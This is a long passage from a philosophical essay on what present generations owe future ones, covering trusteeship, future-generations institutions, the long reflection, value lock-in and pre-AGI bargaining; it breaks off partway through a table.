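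Brown Weiss draws three duties from this. Conserving options means keeping natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to solve their own problems and satisfy their own values. Conserving quality means passing the planet on in no worse condition than we received it. Conserving access means giving living people fair use of what they inherited and preserving that access for their successors. To distinguish the first two, she imagines a trust that owns shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If the trustee swaps them for weaker companies of the same kinds, quality falls but diversity stays the same. If the trustee puts everything into one oil company, the trust may keep its value but loses its diversity.

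Brown Weiss says that none of this requires us to predict what later people will prefer, and that seems mostly right. The founders can store twelve kinds of seed without knowing which crops their descendants will like. The difficulty is deciding which options count. Brown Weiss allows a generation to use up some of a resource if it passes on enough income and knowledge for later people to develop substitutes. Gaba replies that most decisions to exploit a resource trade one set of options for another. If the founders clear the forest to make farmland, they rule out some ways of life and make others possible, and somebody has to judge whether the trade was good.

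She also answers the non-identity problem by arguing that the rights belong to generations as groups, whoever turns out to be in them. A generation can therefore complain about a ruined planet even if none of its members would have existed had the planet been protected. This works if a group can have a complaint that none of its members has, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that wrongs are always done to individuals.

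In *Representing Future Generations*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2010) gives the trustee a narrower job, which is to protect the democratic process rather than later citizens' whole welfare. He thinks democracies are biased towards the present, partly because they respond to living voters and partly because politicians hold office only briefly. He grants that we know little about what distant people will need, though we can be fairly confident that they will not want toxic chemicals or foul air. He takes this uncertainty as a reason to protect their ability to decide for themselves.

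Thompson offers two versions of this duty. The less demanding version requires us to leave later citizens at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as we have. He models it on John Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires us to give later citizens as much control as we can without reducing our own.

Thompson accepts some constraints on later majorities, such as those a majority needs to reach a settled and adequately informed judgment. The ban on slavery in plan B would probably pass this test, because a slave has no voice in any decision, and the compulsory faith in plan A would fail it. The two-thirds rule is more doubtful. Waiting for wide agreement may help people settle their views, but plan B also forbids anyone to change the rule. Thompson wants a present majority to leave later ones as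 free as possible to adopt other forms of democracy, including ones that redefine what a majority is.

Thompson's account is very good on political control but rather thin on everything else. Suppose the founders leave excellent voting rules but a poisoned spring. Thompson could object that sick people govern themselves badly, which is true, but that isn't the main reason it is wrong to poison them. We therefore need to combine his idea of trusteeship with another account of what we owe future people, such as Brown Weiss's.

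The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote about the ethics of technology, argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that we cannot take future people's wishes as our guide, because we may have shaped those wishes ourselves. If we produced descendants who were content with a degraded life, their contentment would not excuse us. Jonas argues that we must instead protect their capacity for responsibility, which is roughly their ability to recognise obligations and act on them.

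Jonas's account deals better than the other two with people whose ancestors have conditioned them. The contented islanders of plan A may have clean water, plenty of seed and a vote. If the founders' schools worked so well that nobody can seriously ask whether to keep the faith, Jonas can still say that the founders have taken something important from them. But a trustee who may set aside what people want has only her own idea of responsibility to guide her, and nothing they say could correct her if she were wrong. Jonas also saw some advantages in autocratic government when a society needs to impose sacrifices, which adds to this concern.

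### Who checks the trustee

All of these accounts leave a living person to decide what the beneficiaries' interests require. An ordinary trustee does this too, but the child whose money she holds can grow up and ask how she used it. We will be dead before future people can ask us the same. Thompson concedes that trustees of the future cannot be accountable to the people they represent. A republican would say that this makes the trustee at best a kind master. She also has a conflict of interest, because she and her contemporaries are beneficiaries too. If they decide that it is prudent to burn oil, for example, they get the heat from it.

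Some reformers want proxies, living people who would represent the unborn in parliament. Thompson discusses a proposal by the political theorist Andrew Dobson to let members of environmental groups elect them, which would give those members two votes each and everyone else one. But environmental groups disagree with one another and do not cover everything later people will care about. Kristian Ekeli would instead give every citizen a second vote for special representatives who could delay legislation. The government would decide which groups could put up candidates. Thompson thinks such schemes fail because they try to make representatives of the future look like ordinary ones, who have constituents. Byskov and Hyams (2022), in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose choosing representatives by criteria that future generations could hypothetically accept. This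 may make the choice fairer, but the unborn would still have no way to remove a bad representative.

Thompson prefers guardians outside the legislature. His model is the Roman tribunes, who defended the common people and could veto laws. A modern version might be an expert commission or a randomly chosen citizens' assembly. It could suspend a law that seemed likely to damage later democracy until a court had reviewed it. It could also make governments justify such damage in "posterity impact statements" and recommend constitutional conventions to reopen old rules. Thompson relies on the guardians to take on the duties of their role, as judges often do.

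There is a little evidence that people vote differently when they vote on someone else's behalf. Tyler John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* cites a Japanese study in which researchers asked parents to vote on behalf of their children. A sizable minority chose a different party from the one they normally supported. But parents know their children and can ask them what they want, so the result is weaker evidence of how anyone would represent people five centuries from now.

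In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill want governments to start with advisory bodies, including permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens. Members would serve for about two years on salaries like those of legislators. In the long run, John and MacAskill would like an upper house devoted to future generations, with the power to block any law. They suggest setting its members' pensions decades afterwards, according to how well their decisions turned out.

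John calls this retrospective accountability and works it out in more detail. Suppose an assembly serves in 2030, and the assembly of 2060 decides what bonus its members deserve. This gives the members of 2030 a reason to think 30 years ahead. To discourage the assembly of 2060 from rewarding whatever helped people in 2060, the assembly of 2090 judges it in turn, partly on how well it judged its predecessors. To earn their own bonus, the members of 2060 need to judge as the members of 2090 would, which gives the members of 2030 a reason to look 60 years ahead. Repeating this can in principle extend their horizon much further.

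If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, the scheme depends on that assembly's motives, because it has no bonus to lose. If people expect it to judge carelessly, the assembly before it has no reason to do its job properly, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier assembly, back to 2030. If nobody knows when the scheme will end, each assembly can expect a successor. Even then, members must value their own bonus, discounted by the chance that it never arrives, more than they value paying one to their predecessors. John writes this condition as γ < 1 − δ. Roughly, if a member has a 40 per cent chance of never collecting her bonus, she must care less than 60 per cent as much about her predecessors' money as about her own.

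Meeting this condition does not guarantee good behaviour. Each assembly could also pay the previous one in full regardless of what it did, expecting the same treatment in return. John thinks this is unlikely, because people tend to follow the mandate of their office and the public would abolish a corrupt assembly. But the public's power to abolish the assembly also partly weakens his argument. The assembly is meant to correct a short-sighted public, which might abolish even an honest assembly that asked it to give up too much.

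Retrospective accountability still seems to be the best reply to the objection, because people who actually live later judge the trustee. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John combines it with assemblies of young people, who are more likely to be alive when that judgment is made. But the auditors of 2060 can only withhold money, not undo what the assembly of 2030 did. If the assembly's decisions shaped their upbringing, they may approve of those decisions for that reason. People living in 2530 never get to judge the assembly directly.

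### Offices that speak for the future

Governments have tried milder versions of these ideas. In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and take reasonable steps to meet them. It also created a commissioner who can review a body's progress and make recommendations, but cannot block decisions. The body must follow the recommendations or publicly explain why it won't. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a relief road for the M4 motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the road in 2019. The First Minister gave its cost and its effect on the environment as his reasons, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made. The same year, a High Court judge refused to hear a challenge to a school closure that relied on the Act, because she thought its duties were too vague and aspirational for individuals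 to enforce in court.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 under a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills, and he could slow a bill down by asking for time to prepare his comments. Nobody replaced him when his term ended in 2006, and the Knesset later abolished the office. John and MacAskill cite this case alongside Hungary's commissioner, whose office they date from 2008 to 2012, and suggest that offices with vetoes or similarly decisive powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle.

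They may be right, but two cases are not much evidence. Shoham could delay bills but had no veto. Hungary demoted its commissioner to a deputy within a general ombudsman's office but did not abolish the post, which Brown Weiss (2024), in *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, still counts among the existing institutions. Weak powers do not guarantee survival either. John and MacAskill praise the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the United States Congress on long-term questions from 1972. It had no formal powers, and Congress closed it in 1995.

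Courts can make binding decisions that protect future people. Brown Weiss reports that national courts in more than 20 countries have relied on fairness between generations or considered future people's interests in their decisions. In 2014, for instance, India's Supreme Court allowed mining in the state of Goa only if a trust fund was set up for future generations. This arrangement is unusually close to a real trust, with a settlor, a fund and a stated purpose. Enforcement still depends on people alive today to bring the cases and decide them.

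United Nations member states had blocked earlier proposals for a guardian of future generations, according to Thompson. In September 2024 they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Declaration is not legally binding. In it, states promised to take later people's interests into account and took note of a proposal for a special envoy, without committing to create one. Their main review of the Declaration is scheduled for the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028, so as of October 2026 they have not had to account collectively for how they have carried it out. The most important legal development since then is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly had requested in 2023. The court said that states should have due regard for future generations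 when they carry out their climate obligations. Gaba found nearly the same phrase too empty to guide a trustee, although a court can decide what it requires case by case.

### Whether a trustee may make anything permanent

Suppose the island's founders are honest trustees who want only what is good for their descendants. It is not clear that they may make even the ban on slavery permanent. A charitable trust can last for ever, but its trustees can usually exchange what it owns for something better, and courts can adapt its purpose if that becomes impossible to carry out. Burke preferred a stricter comparison and described English rights as an "entailed inheritance", a phrase quoted in EBSCO's reference article on the *Reflections*. The holder of an entailed estate may enjoy it but must pass it on to the next heir, and may not sell it even if the heir would be better off with the money.

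Most modern writers leave more room for change. Thompson treats entrenched constitutional prohibitions as a common way of weakening later citizens' control and wants conventions that can reopen them. John would make his assembly's most general goal, the welfare of future generations, almost unchangeable. But two consecutive assemblies could revise the rules for awarding bonuses by supermajority, with the change taking effect only under a third. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that, since we predict the future badly, we might do better to build institutions that keep getting better at improving themselves than to work towards a fixed blueprint.

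The best candidates for permanence are the protections that later people need in order to reject the trustee's other decisions. An islander who is enslaved or has no vote cannot replace a bad trustee or repeal a bad law. This is a good argument for making the ban on slavery permanent, and perhaps some guarantee of a vote, but not any particular voting rule. Yet a trustee can usually leave even these protections to her successors, who will know more than she does and live closer to the people she is trying to protect. She needs to make the ban permanent only if she expects some of her successors to betray the trust. The founders might have good reason to expect that if, for instance, a few settlers are already discussing whom they would like to enslave. Without evidence of that kind, the founders would be restricting their successors because of an unsupported suspicion.

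## The case for keeping later choices open

A trustee who is wary of binding her successors could leave them the means to live well and let them choose their own ends. The economist Robert Solow held a very strong version of this view. He said that we don't know what people in the distant future will like or want, that it is none of our business anyway, and that we owe them only a general capacity to be as well off as we are. In a 1992 lecture, *An Almost Practical Step toward Sustainability*, he argued that if "sustainability" is more than a slogan, it must mean preserving productive capacity for the indefinite future. Like Gaba's trustee, a society may therefore use up its oil if it replaces the oil with something else.

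Solow wanted to use a country's national accounts to check this. Economists already subtract the wear on machines and buildings from a year's output, and he would also subtract the value of the natural resources used up. Suppose the island's founders cut timber worth 100 days of labour, after subtracting the work of cutting it. If they invest 60 days' worth in a mill and use the rest for a feast, they have taken 40 days' worth of capacity from their descendants. If they invest all 100, they have taken nothing, and they haven't had to guess how their descendants will want to live.

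However, the founders are comparing the forest with the mill by their own tastes. If later islanders would rather have an old wood to walk in than the mill, they have lost something, even if the founders valued the two equally. Solow made exceptions for unique things such as Yosemite, but deciding what is unique enough requires some view of what later people will care about. Brown Weiss's duty to conserve options has the same problem. Productive capacity is also not enough by itself. The islanders could be rich under plan A and still have no say over whom they marry, so anyone who wants to let them choose their own ends must leave them freedom as well as wealth.

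### A child's right to an open future

Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) explains how we can violate somebody's freedom before she can use it. He argues that some of a child's rights are adult rights that others hold in trust for her. A small girl can't choose a career or a religion yet, but her parents can already close most of them to her before she grows up. One of his cases is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An eighth-grade education may be enough for life on an Amish farm, but it rules out many other ways of life.

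The founders of plan A do much the same to whole generations, but unlike a child, those generations do not exist yet. Parents can notice whether their child prefers music to farming. Feinberg's argument relies on this, because parents help to form the very person whose freedom they should protect. He answers that the child helps to form herself from early on, and does so more as she grows, so good parents can follow her lead. The founders cannot get this guidance from people who have not been born.

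Parents' power over a child also ends. When the girl comes of age, she may spend her savings and close off any of her own options. But by the time a generation of islanders comes of age, it has the next one to look after, so if it must keep every option open for its successors, it never gets to use any itself.

Parents restrict children partly because children choose badly. Later islanders will be competent adults who may know much more than the founders, so the usual justification for paternalism doesn't apply to them. The case for leaving decisions to them is therefore stronger than it is for children.

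### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity keep its options open until it has worked out what it wants. They call this period the long reflection, and in *The Precipice* Ord makes it the second of three phases.

The first phase is to reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. MichaelA (2020), in *What is existential security?*, quotes Ord's arithmetic. At a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent but fell by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be (1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.009)(1 − 0.0081)…, or about 90 per cent. People therefore need both to get through the present dangers and to have institutions that keep lowering the risk.

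In the second phase, people would debate which future is best and put off any bold step that might lock in much of the future until they were confident enough about it. Ord's examples include genetically changing human biology. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that MacAskill adds settling space, because the first settlers' laws could determine who may use other worlds. People could still make minor changes, and major ones they were already confident about.

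Ord wants the reflection to end in a final answer, which he describes in pages quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022). If moral questions have true answers, people would look for those. If not, they would look for the answer they would converge on under ideal reflection. If even convergence is impossible, they would look for the best compromise among the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies between them. In the third phase, humanity would act on the result.

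Ord guesses that the long reflection would be worth "centuries (or more)". MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers nothing compared with the billions of years that might follow. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he presents the reflection as a goal that people with very different values could share, presumably because each can hope to persuade the others.

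Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that people cannot reach the second phase without making some of the decisions they meant to postpone. Removing the risk of nuclear war, for example, might take a global government or a single power with all the nuclear weapons, and either would shape the future as much as almost anything the participants could decide. MacAskill also hopes that the participants might have enhanced their intelligence, but whether to enhance ourselves is one of the questions they are supposed to discuss. The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* concludes that two distinct stages may make no sense, because people constantly have to trade off safety against keeping options open.

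Stocker seems right about this, but the point weakens the timetable more than the case for keeping choices open. People who can't postpone every irreversible decision can still postpone some, and they can choose the safety measures that are easiest to undo.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. In *Viatopia*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, he defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to the higher ground that lost adventurers should climb even if they don't know where they are going. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, the pursuit of a particular ideal society, and with "protopianism", the approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have a bad record, and that protopians would struggle if AI far beyond human ability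 created many huge problems at once.

A viatopia would have what MacAskill calls societal primary goods, which are useful whatever people are aiming for. He borrows the idea from Rawls and suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants a society to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill now thinks it might not take very long, because AI could do much of the thinking.

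A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of a worthless one would qualify. So would a society that had closed off every future except a single excellent one. If plan A's faith were the best way to live, the island could be a viatopia under a compulsory charter.

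Someone could deny this on MacAskill's view, because he counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome. If they object to how the founders imposed the faith, they can give the result a low value. But the definition doesn't require open options. Open options matter as long as we don't know which future is best, so viatopia is a good answer to the knowledge version of the objection. On the power version, later people should get to choose even if we do know which future is best.

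MacAskill also posted the essay to the EA Forum as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where readers raised other doubts. David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The question is easy to answer for peace and abundance, since war and poverty get in the way of almost anything people might want, but harder for the rules of debate. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so whoever arranges a debate to let the better ones win needs a prior view of what a good argument is.

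### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. *What We Owe the Future* describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that if nobody intervened, the cultures best at conquering, outbreeding or absorbing others would spread, whether or not they had better values. He therefore favours free speech, fairly free migration, political experiments, and perhaps laws that stop any one country from becoming too populous.

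*The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking*, Prospect's 2022 review of the book, describes this approach as a focus on "meta-values", which help a society improve its morality without settling any particular issue. In his review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein accepts Schliesser's objection that openness is itself a contested value, and also that future people may regret it. He still thinks an open society is the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

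The protections can also conflict with one another. MacAskill treats migration as some evidence of which societies are better to live in. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that a population cap would keep people out of the most attractive countries and so remove that evidence.

The paradox can justify fixing some of plan B's rules more easily than others. The ban on slavery is easy to justify because it preserves far more options than it removes. The two-thirds rule is harder to justify because, although it prevents a bare majority from locking in a way of life, it protects any way of life that a larger majority has locked in. If two-thirds of the adults voted for plan A's compulsory faith in the second year, a minority of believers could keep it in force after most people had stopped believing.

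The founders could repair plan B by making more things permanent, such as freedom of religion, free speech and a right to set up new schools. Each addition would make it harder to return to plan A, but after enough of them plan B would prescribe a liberal way of life in some detail. A simpler repair is to require two-thirds of the adults to pass a law but only half to repeal it. Then no law could last once the living stopped supporting it. This rule favours having few laws, so it still passes on a preference of the founders, but it leaves later islanders much freer than the original plan B does.

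### The option to do terrible things

Under plan C, the islanders could introduce slavery in year five. If the aim is to keep options open, that option seems to count along with the rest.

A defender of openness can say that options belong to people, and that slavery destroys far more options than it adds. This reply works well for slavery but less well for other wrongs. A hen in a battery cage suffers, and the loss of a choice between ways of life is hardly the main thing wrong with her situation. People who object to battery farming need a reason other than openness, and once they have one, they may want to lock it in too.

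A better reply is that leaving later people free to do wrong doesn't mean permitting the wrong now. The founders can ban slavery by ordinary law, punish anyone who breaks it and teach their children why they passed it. They give up only the guarantee that later islanders will keep the law. How much they lose depends on how likely their descendants are to bring slavery back, which in turn depends on whether values tend to improve when people are free to change them.

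Some options are also dangerous to keep. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the United States and Russia kept samples of the virus. Scientists can still study it, but a laboratory accident could bring the disease back. The advice to keep options open doesn't settle whether to destroy the samples, because someone still has to weigh what later people might gain from them against the harm the virus might do.

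### Nuclear waste and when to stop

Keeping options open seems to have no natural end, since every generation can say that its successors will know more. Stocker asks why people who had debated for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. He also points out that some 500 generations would have to make large sacrifices, such as giving up new technologies they wanted, for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether the living should be caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on. Anyone who expected the delay to fail would also have a reason to break it first, for instance by claiming part of the galaxy before a rival did.

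Solow's version avoids much of this problem, because each generation may build and spend as it likes if it replaces what it uses. Ord answers that people should stop reflecting once they are confident enough in the broad shape of their aims. This makes sense on the knowledge version, since a commitment made after 10,000 years of debate would presumably rest on better information than one made today. But the generation that commits takes choices away from its successors, which all the earlier generations refrained from doing, and on the power version the 500th generation has no more right to do this than the first.

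Countries with nuclear power face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether to seal their waste deep in rock or leave it retrievable for a while. Later generations might want to remove it because a container is leaking, they have found a safer method of disposal, or they can use the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel. But open tunnels need upkeep and make it easier for thieves to reach the plutonium. If war or economic collapse ended the upkeep, people would be left with an unsealed repository and perhaps no means of closing it. The option to retrieve the waste is therefore most valuable to people with good institutions and dangerous to everyone else.

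A French act of 2006 requires a deep repository for radioactive waste to be reversible for at least 100 years, and only Parliament can authorise its final closure. An act of 2016 defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier decisions and change course. These rules apply to Cigéo, the repository France plans near the village of Bure.

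Finland gave more weight to sparing later people the work of guarding its nuclear waste. At Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto, the company Posiva has designed a repository more than 400 metres underground for copper canisters of spent fuel. Workers are to fill each tunnel with clay once the canisters are in place, so that safety doesn't depend on anyone keeping watch. Later people could still dig the canisters out, but only at great expense.

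Neither country plans to keep its repository open forever. The French minimum of 100 years covers about four generations, who will probably still have the records and skills to use the option. Everyone who lives in the remaining 99,900 years or so will inherit a sealed repository. This seems reasonable, and it suggests a rule that an option should stay open as long as its benefit to the people who might use it outweighs the burden on the people who have to maintain it. Planners have to weigh the two by their own values, but they don't have to decide how anyone should live. The rule is harder to apply to the long reflection. Engineers can estimate when deteriorating tunnels make further waiting too risky, but nobody knows how to estimate when another century of moral debate is no longer worthwhile.

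### Hanson on central power

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who try to protect reflection could create the lock-in they fear. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and impose them for ever, or competition might continue until the values best at spreading become the most common. To prevent the second outcome, MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to halt some changes for a while and to limit competition between cultures. Hanson objects that such institutions make the first outcome more likely, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk.

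In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Hanson argues that irreversible change is common and often comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. Within a few decades, these choices can change a society in ways that would take enormous effort to reverse. Restraining a few actors is enough to prevent a nuclear war, but preventing gradual change for centuries would require supervising almost everyone. Hanson thinks a body that could do this could fairly be called a world government.

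People living under such a government would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and it might never end.

Ord shares some of this concern. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord says that a world government with a single point of control might permanently lock in bad values. He would prefer the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. Whether this minimum is enough depends on what the rules have to prevent. A treaty against claiming other planets needs fairly limited powers, while stopping customs from gradually changing would need something like the government Hanson describes. Ord is mainly worried about bold steps, so Hanson's objection applies less to him than to MacAskill, whose limits on population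 and cultural dominance would also regulate gradual change.

A post on the EA Forum, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, grants that the long reflection might never end but argues that the alternatives are worse. AI might destroy humanity, or economic pressure might change the values of emulated human minds until little we care about was left. The post adds that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution, so people may be well suited to a static world. Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a world of emulated minds, replies in the comments that he would prefer even an unregulated version of that world to an endless reflection. The dispute is therefore partly about which values should survive. Another commenter notes that AI and brain emulation may arrive within a century or two, so a debate lasting many centuries could finish too late to affect them.

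Hanson's fear of lock-in under a world government is also in some tension with his view of AI. He doubts that immortality would keep an AI's values stable, and points out that firms, cities and nations outlive their members but still change their values a great deal. If he is right, a world government's values might change too. He could reply that competition forces firms and nations to change, and that a world government would have no rivals. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to prefer several powers that check one another to a single guardian of open debate.

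Schliesser similarly thinks that people who value cultural change should study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, and that different values can coexist without permanent war. MacAskill mentions a related idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick as a possible viatopia, in which many communities pursue their own ideals, people may leave any of them, and none may impose its ideal on the others. The islanders could try this by dividing into three villages with different ways of life. They would still need a way to stop one village from conquering the others or refusing to let its people leave, and a guard strong enough to do that might be able to take over all three. The villages could reduce this risk by each commanding part of the guard, but two of them could then combine against the third.

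## The case for fixing some values in advance

If the three villages fear that two of them will one day combine against the third, they could agree now that no village may ever conquer another, and make the agreement impossible to repeal. Nobody knows yet which village would be the victim, so all three have a reason to sign. But the agreement would also bind their descendants, who might want different terms. People who argue for fixing some values in advance think such an agreement is sometimes worth making anyway.

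### Protections that may need to be permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn in *AGI and Lock-in* that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They also suggest that it might be good to enshrine a few things, such as basic human rights, for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from eventually locking in bad values. If the islanders ban slavery by ordinary law, the ban lasts only as long as the majority supports it. Would-be slaveholders who controlled the island for ten years could write an unalterable charter of their own, even if every earlier generation had opposed them.

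The argument is strongest for things that must not happen even once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of weapons that could cause civilisation to collapse. Suppose a ban on such a weapon holds in 99 years out of every 100, and each year without the ban carries a 5 per cent chance that someone uses it. Over 1,000 years there would be ten unprotected years, and the chance that someone uses the weapon in at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

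A lapse in free speech is less dangerous, because people can usually restore free speech later, unless the censors have used the lapse to make that impossible. Slavery is somewhere in between, because later islanders could free the slaves but could not give them back the years they had lost. But almost every serious wrong causes some loss that can't be undone, and we don't usually conclude that every law against such a wrong should be impossible to repeal. Permanence seems necessary mainly where a single lapse could end people's ability to recover from it.

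The knowledge version of the objection is weak against a ban on civilisation-ending weapons. Whatever later people want, nearly all of them will need a civilisation to get it, much as Kavka's young woman will need food whatever she does in retirement. The objection becomes stronger as the list of protections grows. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that a libertarian group might want very long-lasting constraints against interfering with individual freedom. The libertarians would presumably call these basic rights, but their opponents might see some of them as a permanent ban on redistribution. Hypothetical consent would likewise support the weapons ban but probably not one party's theory of property.

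A republican could accept the weapons ban for the same reason as the slavery ban, since it takes away little except a power to end everybody else's choices. But a ban that must never lapse needs an enforcer that never weakens, and this enforcer would have to stop any rival from becoming strong enough to ignore it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what a dominant institution might have to prevent in order to survive indefinitely: other people building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle space on their own. The enforcer of a permanent weapons ban would have to do almost the same things. If the islanders banned gunpowder for ever, they would need inspectors in every shed, and those inspectors could also look for heretics. So a permanent protection can strengthen the power version of the objection even if nobody objects to the protection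 itself.

### Acting before somebody else does

People who decide that they have no right to bind future generations may still live alongside others who are willing to do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a general reason to expect that society will eventually fix some of its features. If society has the same small chance every year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1 per cent a year, for example, the probability is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000.

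The chance need not stay the same. As in Ord's calculations about extinction, if a risk keeps falling, the event may never happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that if every such state had become permanently unlikely, this would suggest that society had already stabilised itself to some minimal degree. That seems right, but this minimal stability might be no more than a lasting habit of dividing power, which is much less than a charter.

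They also think lock-in could result from much more modest aims. If AI made technological change and wars happen far faster than they do now, leaders might have to make society unusually stable just to stay alive and in power for a natural lifespan. They might, for instance, set up central enforcement of international agreements. Once that was in place, making it last many times longer could take little extra effort.

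If somebody is likely to fix values anyway, then abstaining is not neutral. Fixing values now has the better expected result when

V(now) > (1 − h) × V(later) + h × V(bad)

Here h is the chance that others fix bad values while we wait. V(now) is how good the future would be if we fixed our present values, V(later) is how good it would be if we waited and nobody fixed bad values in the meantime, and V(bad) is how good it would be if somebody did. Suppose the founders rate these three outcomes at 60, 80 and 10. They rate V(later) above V(now) because their descendants will know more than they do. Waiting is then worth 80 − 70h, which is less than 60 when h is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If h is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 66 and they should wait. If h is 40 per cent, waiting is worth only 52 and they should fix their values now.

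The threshold depends heavily on guesses. If the rivals want permanent slavery and the founders rate that at −200, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. If the founders have overrated their own values and V(now) is really 40, it rises to 57 per cent. People can easily overrate their values because they judge them by those same values.

The comparison also leaves out other things the founders could do. Suppose they can cut the risk from 40 to 20 per cent by guarding the meeting house, but doing so takes 5 points off the value of waiting. Waiting is then worth 80 − 14 − 5 = 61, slightly more than fixing their values at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe another possibility, in which people first make society very stable in other ways, then settle on their values gradually over hundreds of years as they become more confident. This could look like the long reflection, but they point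 out that a small group in power could also do it.

A more serious omission is any wrong that the founders do by binding people. The formula compares how good the results are, not who chose them. One could subtract a penalty from V(now), and a penalty of 10 would raise the threshold to about 43 per cent. But many people who hold the power version would refuse to put any number on the wrong. In their view, founders can't justify binding people by saying that somebody else would have written a worse charter, just as a burglar has no right to a family's silver even if the next burglar would have taken more and the family may be better off.

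The argument is somewhat stronger against the consent version. If a permanent charter is certain to come, the descendants will not have agreed to it whoever writes it, so their lack of consent is no reason to prefer one author to another. But this holds only if h is close to 100 per cent. At the threshold of 29 per cent, there is a 71 per cent chance that nobody would have imposed a charter if the founders had waited, so the founders would be taking away their descendants' choice in order to prevent something that probably would not have happened.

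It also answers part of the knowledge version, because the founders need to know only how much better their own charter is than the one they fear, not what is best for later people. But their rivals will believe the same about their own charter. Imagine two groups of settlers who each rate their own charter at 60 and the other's at 10. At first neither plans to fix anything. Then one group hears that the other has been discussing a charter, raises its estimate of h and starts drafting one as a precaution. The other group hears about the draft and does the same. Both estimates can pass 29 per cent in this way, and each group's decision to act would then follow correctly from its own ratings and estimate.

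The founders can therefore use the formula to justify a race, because it leaves out the effect of their own actions on h. Before using it, they should ask what the risk would be if they promised not to write a charter and let the other group check that they kept the promise.

### Deals that depend on uncertainty

Rivals who fear each other's charters could also agree to share control. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, argues that they may have to do so before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would greatly speed up intellectual and technological progress. His reason is that some deals that benefit both sides are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, just as you can insure your house against lightning only before it is struck. Moorhouse is responding to the many people who think we should postpone lasting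 agreements until we understand the world after the explosion.

His main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Instead, they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

The deal guarantees each country 5,000 units, which is about the same as the gamble's average result. But Moorhouse assumes that each extra unit matters less to a country that already has many, so that going from 1 unit to 10 is as big an improvement as going from 1,000 to 10,000. He represents this with a logarithm. Winning the gamble scores log₁₀(10,000) = 4 and losing scores log₁₀(1) = 0, for an average of 2. A guaranteed 100 units would also score 2, so each country should choose the deal, or any other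 guarantee above 100 units, over the gamble.

Since each needs only 100 units to be satisfied, there are 9,800 left to bargain over. Moorhouse calls this the surplus, and it shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Gamble's worth to the stronger side | Gamble's worth to the weaker side | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
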